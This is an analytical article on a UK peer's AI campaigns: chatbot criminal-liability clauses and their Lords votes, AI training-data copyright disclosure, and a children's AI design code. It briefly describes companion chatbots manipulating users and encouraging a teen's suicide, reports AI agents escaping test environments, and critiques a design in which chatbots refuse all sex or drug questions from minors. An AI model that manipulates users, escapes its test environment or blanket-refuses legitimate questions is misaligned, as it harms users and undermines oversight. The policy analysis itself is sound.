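Providers would have to test their products for these risks, keep the assessment up to date and reduce the risks they found. The clause set out in some detail how they should do this. For example, a chatbot would refer users who asked about suicide to the Samaritans and users who asked about a current election to the Electoral Commission. Makers of companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship, would also have to assess risks such as sycophancy and emotional manipulation, and set limits on emotional intimacy.

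The clause contained a serious drafting error. As printed in the UK Parliament's list of motions for the April debate, the clause required a companion chatbot to have language suggesting that its relationship with the user "is or should be exclusive of other relationships". Kidron plainly meant the opposite. Parliament could have corrected the error in minutes, but it was still in the text a month after peers had voted for the first clause. Such a mistake matters more in a criminal offence than in guidance.

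The third clause let Ofcom ask a court to restrict a chatbot in Britain, and required it to consider doing so quickly where life was at risk. Under the fourth, a director or manager would share the company's guilt if the offence took place with that person's "consent or connivance". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who backed the amendments, told peers that they held senior executives "personally liable" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). But this test, which is standard in British company offences, is fairly demanding. Carelessness does not satisfy it, so an executive who merely failed to ask questions would not have been guilty.

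The fifth clause set out defences for police work, Ofcom's work and safety testing. It also protected a provider that could prove it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a clear way to report bad content. The sixth gave users a right not to suffer serious harm from such content, and let them ask a court to order the provider to act. This was her answer to the lack of redress, but only the user could apply and the clause did not provide for compensation, so it would have done little for a family whose child had already died.

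### Three votes

The Lords passed amendment 422D by 203 votes to 148 on 18 March. UK Parliament's record shows support from every group except Labour, only three of whose peers voted for it. Later that day the Lords also passed a government amendment by 83 votes to 64, with Kidron voting against. This amendment gave the Secretary of State the power to change the Online Safety Act by regulations to cover illegal AI-generated content.

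The House of Commons Library (2026) counted 532 Lords amendments to the bill, of which the government had opposed 27. On 14 April the Commons rejected all six of Kidron's clauses and offered an amendment in lieu. It requires ministers to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards making the regulations, unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. Kidron called this "process, not action". On 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on her version and lost by 115 votes to 121.

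She lost because many of her supporters were absent, although few had changed their minds. Between the two votes, her Conservative support fell from 79 to 46, her crossbench support from 45 to 23 and her support among the bishops from nine to one. The government's total also fell, but by much less. If seven of the absent peers had voted with her, the clauses would have returned to the Commons, which could have rejected them again.

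### One chatbot under both laws

A 14-year-old boy might spend every night talking to a companion chatbot that sends messages insisting it is a real girl, pleading with him to stay whenever he tries to leave, and eventually encouraging him to kill himself.

All three kinds of behaviour fall within Kidron's text. Prosecutors could charge the company, which would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable steps, and the boy could ask a court for an order. But Ofcom's power to seek restrictions applied only to providers that the Online Safety Act already regulated. It would not have covered a stand-alone chatbot outside the Act, which was the gap Kidron had set out to close. The clauses also did not specify how British prosecutors would deal with a company based abroad, as many chatbot makers are.

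The Act as passed would not affect this chatbot until ministers made regulations. These could require its provider to protect users from illegal content. That would probably cover encouraging suicide, which is already a crime. It would not cover pretending to be human or pleading, because neither is illegal. Ofcom could fine the company for breaking its duties, but it already has difficulty collecting fines. The boy's parents would still have nowhere to complain.

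Kidron said the power was "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". It could cover almost any service that can generate content with AI, but officials told her they intended something narrower and could not promise to include search or other generative AI. She went too far in saying that Parliament would have no oversight, because, as Hanson pointed out, it can reject the regulations. However, it cannot amend them, and rejecting a weak set would leave children with no new protection. Because the area is so sensitive, another peer urged caution about such "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers rewrite an Act (Parallel Parliament).

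### Should the law punish an accident?

The disagreement over intention was sharpest on 2 March, in a debate on a similar offence proposed by the government for tools that make intimate images. Kidron complained that this offence, too, covered people who meant harm but missed companies that had not bothered to build in protections. Baroness Levitt answered that the criminal law very rarely punishes accidents and that regulation is sometimes the better tool. Kidron replied that anyone who accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass".

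The food safety analogy is better than Levitt allowed. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a business can be guilty of selling substandard food without proof of intent, but has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Kidron's chatbot clauses worked in much the same way. A careful company whose product went wrong in a way it could not have foreseen would have had a defence, so the clauses targeted negligence more than pure accident.

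The analogy is weaker when it comes to defining harm. A laboratory can test a pie for salmonella, but people will disagree about whether a paragraph "encourages activity which threatens public safety". A novelist, for example, might want a convincing account of an attack. A determined user can also coax a chatbot into answers that its maker tried to prevent, whereas a diner plays no part in contaminating the pie. This vagueness is a more serious objection to her text than the lack of intent, particularly when the penalty could be five years in prison. Narrower offences, limited to children and a few well-defined failures, would have been easier to defend. She did tell peers that she was willing to work with both sides of the House to perfect the wording.

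Hanson also argued that a single regime under the Online Safety Act would be coherent and easier to enforce. Companies would certainly find one set of duties simpler than two. Kidron replied that ministers were adding duties to a system that already lacked speed and effective enforcement. Her evidence for that was good, but criminal trials are also slow and require a higher standard of proof than a regulator's fine. Her case for going outside the regime is strongest on redress, which the government's plan does not offer.

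The law firm RPC, in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), said her clauses could make companies responsible for what customers do with their products in private. It saw no immediate risk to developers but advised them to check their training material and test their safeguards thoroughly. If many firms took that advice, the proposal would have had some effect without becoming law.

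In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a broader case against restricting chatbots. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, she argues that many American bills copy measures that did not work for social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. Kidron's text is partly open to this criticism. It required highly effective age assurance for any chatbot capable of producing the content that the Online Safety Act treats as most harmful to children, such as pornography. Most general-purpose chatbots could produce some of that content if their safeguards failed, so many adults would have had to prove their age. But the text also required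 annual transparency reports and specific safeguards, which is much of what Ambrose recommends. The parental controls she prefers would depend on parents turning them on.

### Where the rules stand

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The progress report on AI regulations is due by the end of December. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, reported in June that the government's planned restrictions on under-16s were expected to include curbs on chatbots. These would address some of Kidron's concerns about companion chatbots, but 16- and 17-year-olds, whom her clauses covered, would still depend on the AI regulations for protection.

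Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November. The figures measure use, not harm, so a child who asks for help with fractions counts the same as one who confides in a chatbot every night. Kidron's companion clauses were written for the second child, and a duty confined to illegal content would leave most of that child's relationship with the chatbot unregulated.

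## Copyright, transparency and her case for regulating AI companies

Kidron's proposals on chatbots and abuse images rest on an argument she applies to the whole technology industry. In a March 2026 debate reprinted by Parallel Parliament, she told peers that it was not okay to put a product into the world without "any responsibility for the harm it causes". On a British Council podcast (2025), she had compared digital devices with baby buggies, radios and cars, which nobody may sell unless they are safe.

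She calls the technology industry's escape from such rules "tech exceptionalism". *Tech tantrums* (Kidron, 2024) argued that the growth of AI made it urgent to tackle this exceptionalism. In December 2025 she told the Lords that the term means the laws that apply "to the rest of our lives" do not apply to technology, and that tens of millions of dollars of lobbying protect this exemption.

That debate was about pornography, and it showed how hard the principle is to apply. The British Board of Film Classification vets pornography sold on disc, but nobody vets most online pornography. Kidron supported an amendment to close the gap with a new offence. Baroness Levitt accepted the principle, but objected that a court would have to guess how the board would have classified a film it had never seen. By March 2026 ministers had promised a plan on "how, not whether" to bring the two regimes together.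 Levitt's objection was sound, because offline law often relies on somebody inspecting the product first. Applying it online therefore means setting up an inspector as well as extending a statute.

Kidron also argues that companies design their products around what makes them money. "Show me the incentive and I will show you the design," she told peers, paraphrasing the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. She therefore backed Baroness Owen's proposal to fine services for every 24 hours they fail to remove an intimate image shared without consent.

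She thinks governments tolerate bad incentives because they are too close to the companies. In a January 2025 speech, quoted in *Baroness Kidron's speech regarding UK AI legislation* (Willison, 2025), she said ministers were "hooked on the delusion" that Britain's interests align with Silicon Valley's. She later accused Sir Keir Starmer of "appeasing" the companies, which the government denied (Morton, *Starmer 'appeasing' big tech firms, says online safety campaigner*, BBC). After the Ministry of Defence awarded the American company Palantir a £240 million contract to support operational decisions, she argued that a state has no sovereignty over systems it cannot inspect, audit or leave (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). This argument is stronger because it does not depend on guessing ministers' motives.

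### What AI training takes

The copyright dispute tested all of these beliefs at once. A generative model learns from billions of examples, many of them protected by copyright. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), training turns the information in these works into statistical representations of the world. Copyright protects an author's expression but lets anyone use the facts, so developers can argue that a model only learns from the works. But they must copy the works to train it, and British law generally gives the owner control over copying. The model may also compete with the people whose work it was trained on.

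In December 2024 the government began a consultation on four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception with an opt-out. It preferred the last, under which developers could have copied an illustrator's drawings without asking unless the illustrator had reserved their rights.

Most respondents rejected the opt-out. Creators called it impractical, while some in the AI sector complained that it was stricter than the rules in other countries and would not attract developers. Only 3% of respondents backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of public opinion, since most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rights holders and many followed template letters.

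The government's preferred package included transparency about training data in return for the exception, but Kidron wanted only the transparency. She argued that copyright law needed enforcing, not changing, and the law firm BCLP quotes her as saying that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce".

### Who would have told whom

Kidron proposed her first copyright amendment in early 2024, while Parliament was considering a competition bill and Labour was in opposition. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, speaking for Labour, hoped that the bill would deliver "long-overdue copyright protection". By 2025 Jones was the minister resisting Kidron's amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

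The version that peers backed on 12 May 2025 would have made AI companies disclose the copyright material they had trained on, and the Information Commissioner would have enforced this (BCLP's *AI and Copyright* (2025)). Kidron then compromised twice. Her next version left ministers to write the regulations after publishing their own report. Amendment 49F, printed in full in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), would have required only a ministerial statement and a draft bill within three months of that report. Even if the Commons had accepted it, companies would not have had to disclose anything until Parliament passed another Act.

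The draft bill would have had to cover any business offering an AI model to a significant number of British users, or treating them as a target market, wherever the business was based. Each would have had to give copyright owners enough information to identify three things:

- which of their works it had used
- how it had got access to them
- which third parties had supplied the data

The duty would have run from the first stage of training to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers.

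If a model imitates a novelist well, she may suspect that it was trained on her books, but she cannot prove it. Under such a duty, the company might have to tell her that it used two of her novels, which came in a dataset bought from another firm. She would then know whom to sue or ask for a licence fee. Her case would be fairly strong if the copying took place in Britain, but if it took place abroad, she might have no claim in a British court despite having the evidence. According to the government's report, developers often train where copyright law is most flexible, and training without a licence is lawful, or arguably lawful, under certain conditions in the United States, the EU and Japan. Kidron calls the practice theft, which is too strong a word for copying that was legal where it happened.

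### Five defeats for the government

Peers first added disclosure to the bill at report stage, and MPs removed it. On 7 May the Commons also rejected, by 286 votes to 88, a new clause to make web crawlers and general-purpose models comply with British copyright law (TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025)). Peers restored disclosure on 12 May. Within days ministers had it removed by citing financial privilege, the Commons' claim to the last word on measures that cost public money. On 19 May peers backed the milder version by 287 votes to 118, the news site PYMNTS reported. MPs rejected that too three days later.

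The Lords passed amendment 49F on 2 June by 242 votes to 116. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records 95 Conservatives, 57 Liberal Democrats, 57 crossbenchers and seven Labour rebels in favour. The Commons rejected it the next day by 317 to 185 (Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025)). Peers defeated the government once more before giving way on 11 June.

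Ministers most often objected that this was the wrong bill for her amendments. Kidron replied that parliamentary clerks had accepted them and that the government had promoted the bill as unlocking the power of data. TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records that on 7 May ministers themselves had changed the bill's title to mention copyright works and the development of AI, which made their objection hard to sustain.

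Jones had a better argument about timing. She said the amendment would prejudge the consultation and constrain the technical working groups, and that the elected House had already rejected the idea three times. Further delay would also hold up the rest of the bill, including the data preservation notices that Kidron had spent years securing. Kidron answered that the government disliked every draft but offered none of its own, and that creators, who made up most of the respondents to the consultation, would be very happy if the government acted at once.

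Technology companies said they supported transparency but wanted high-level commitments led by industry, to keep the cost proportionate. Kidron, who had just held a five-hour meeting with creators, AI companies and technical experts, reported "myriad technical solutions" and general agreement that the technology would follow once the incentives changed. Her amendment also allowed lighter rules for small firms.

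Many developers said that exceptions to copyright would support AI innovation in Britain. Kidron argued that free copying instead lets the American giants "sew up" the market before British start-ups can grow, and said British AI companies had worked alongside her throughout. But the giants can most easily afford licences, so some start-ups may well prefer an exception. The government's own report found it uncertain whether reform would bring significant AI investment to Britain, which weakens the government's original case for the opt-out.

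During the debate on 2 June Jones offered concessions: a report within nine months, two extra topics (enforcement and AI systems developed abroad), and a progress statement after six months if the work was unfinished. A Labour peer suggested that Kidron had won. She replied that she expected one of her amendments to make it into the bill, "because that is what winning looks like to me", but none did. The Act required the report and an economic assessment of the four options by 18 March 2026 (Slaughter and May (2026)).

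### After the report

The report, published on the last permitted day, dropped the opt-out as the government's preferred option and did not choose another. It accepted that transparency helps copyright owners assert their rights, but proposed only to develop best practice with industry and monitor the disclosure rules already in force in the EU and parts of the United States. The government repeated this position in August 2026 in *Protect creators' rights*, its response to Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure.

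By October it was unclear which department now led on AI and copyright, and Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). She also asked when the government would launch its consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which had been planned for the summer, and when it would publish its review of best practice on transparency. Meanwhile, Kidron pressed ministers to promise that the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in AI, would not back companies that train on copyright works without a licence.

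Ministers would probably have dropped the opt-out anyway, given the response to the consultation, but the repeated defeats in the Lords made it much harder to defend. British creators therefore keep the rights they had in 2024, but still have no general way of finding out who has used their work.

### The children's AI code

The same demand for traceable data appears in 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025), for which Kidron wrote the preface. It extends the approach of the Children's Code from personal data to the whole life of an AI system, and it covers systems that affect children without their ever using them. It is voluntary, although 5Rights wants regulators to make its provisions enforceable. A developer works through nine stages, going back whenever something changes:

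| Stage | What the developer settles or checks |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Who makes decisions, and whether the team has enough time, money and expertise in child development |
| Intentions | What problem the system should solve, and whether a simpler technology would do |
| Data | Where the data came from, and whether it is lawful, accurate and representative of the children affected |
| Development | What the system optimises for, and how it responds when children use it in unintended ways |
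| Deployment | Whether the remaining risks are low enough for top executives to approve a launch |
| Monitoring | Whether the system still works as intended, and how a person can override it |
| Transparency | Whether children and others can find out what the system does and what risks it carries |
| Redress | Whether a child can easily complain, get an explanation and appeal |
| Decommissioning | How to retire the system responsibly |

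The system must meet nine criteria, including being safe, fair, reliable and suited to children's stage of development. If it fails one, the developer must change it, test it again and record the result.

One of the code's examples is an app that writes training programmes for football coaches. Its developer would need performance data for children of different ages, and an expert to check what is normal for each group, so that the app does not set exercises that are too harsh for a young child. A content rule would not cover this app, because a training plan is not harmful content. It also would not cover a pedestrian crossing that gives a seven-year-old too little time to cross, but the code does.

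The code requires precautions based on the risk to children, regardless of the company's size. A start-up with an image generator must guard against abuse images as thoroughly as a large firm. A parcel-delivery chatbot may need no extra measures, even if a large firm runs it.

The data stage is the hardest to satisfy. The code allows a developer to use only datasets whose supply chain it can audit or whose supplier's assurances it can trust. A small company that builds a homework app on another company's general-purpose model can seldom audit the model's data, so it would have to rely on assurances. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in the law, which leaves powerful developers too free to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. A voluntary code cannot fix that, because the general-purpose model's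 developer can decline to answer the smaller company's questions.

### A general AI bill, schools and ministers' powers

Kidron has never made a general AI law her main aim. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced a general AI bill in the Lords in 2023. When peers debated it in 2024, she stressed the value of regulating AI field by field but defended his bill because the government was not acting. In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, said ministers would regulate largely through existing regulators but were also looking at a bill that "would go across" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Six months later another minister, Lord Leong, said he personally thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything.

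In that January 2026 debate Kidron asked for a stronger and more independent AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and for audits in Britain. She said AI would escape human control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible, no one can see clearly" and nobody could intervene in time. Later in the year, after reports of AI agents hacking websites and escaping test environments, she proposed that a cyber security bill include red lines for the most advanced models, according to her website. This was a change of emphasis from the 5Rights code, which had set aside loss of human control to concentrate on everyday risks.

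Amending whichever bill comes along has worked well for her, but adding one more duty to a policing or cyber security bill does not fix the broader problems with the law on AI. The Joint Committee called that law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates it.

In schools, Kidron wants proof that a product helps children to learn before they have to use it. She tabled amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill seeking a statutory code on whether educational technology works, mandatory standards for filtering and monitoring, and a data code for schools. In a keynote for UNESCO in Paris, she argued that AI should not displace the most valuable parts of learning. When ministers announced a consultation on certifying educational technology in 2026, she welcomed it but asked why the certificate would cover only safety, a fair question because a safe product may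 not help children to learn.

Her objection to broad ministerial powers is less consistent. In March 2026 she said the government's power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI gave "one person in one department" absolute power to rewrite years of Parliament's work. Yet two weeks earlier she had described passing a power and leaving the detail to Ofcom and the government as the normal way to legislate. In June 2025 she had also praised her own earlier copyright amendment for letting ministers regulate "in their own image". The cases differ because her copyright amendment confined ministers to one subject. Her complaint is narrower than her rhetoric suggests, since she objects to powers with no clear purpose or deadline.

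### Speed and speech

Critics of AI regulation say it holds back useful technology. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Fortune). He was not talking about Kidron, but her proposals are the kind he had in mind. 5Rights replies that its code "does not call for AI to be slowed down", in a launch statement reposted by YouthLink Scotland. But the code would slow AI down in some cases, because it tells companies to delay or cancel a launch if they have not brought the risks to a manageable level. Kidron would do better to acknowledge this delay and defend it, as people do with medicines and cars.

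The free speech objection applies more strongly to the children's AI code, whose suggested measures include blocking certain prompts and keeping some systems away from children altogether, than to a duty to disclose training data, which stops nobody from saying anything. A cautious company could meet the code's safety criterion by having its chatbot refuse every question about sex or drugs from anyone under 18. That would fail the separate criterion on children's rights, which include access to reliable information, but refusing costs the company less than answering well. If an American state made such a code compulsory, the code would probably face the same First Amendment challenge as California's design code.
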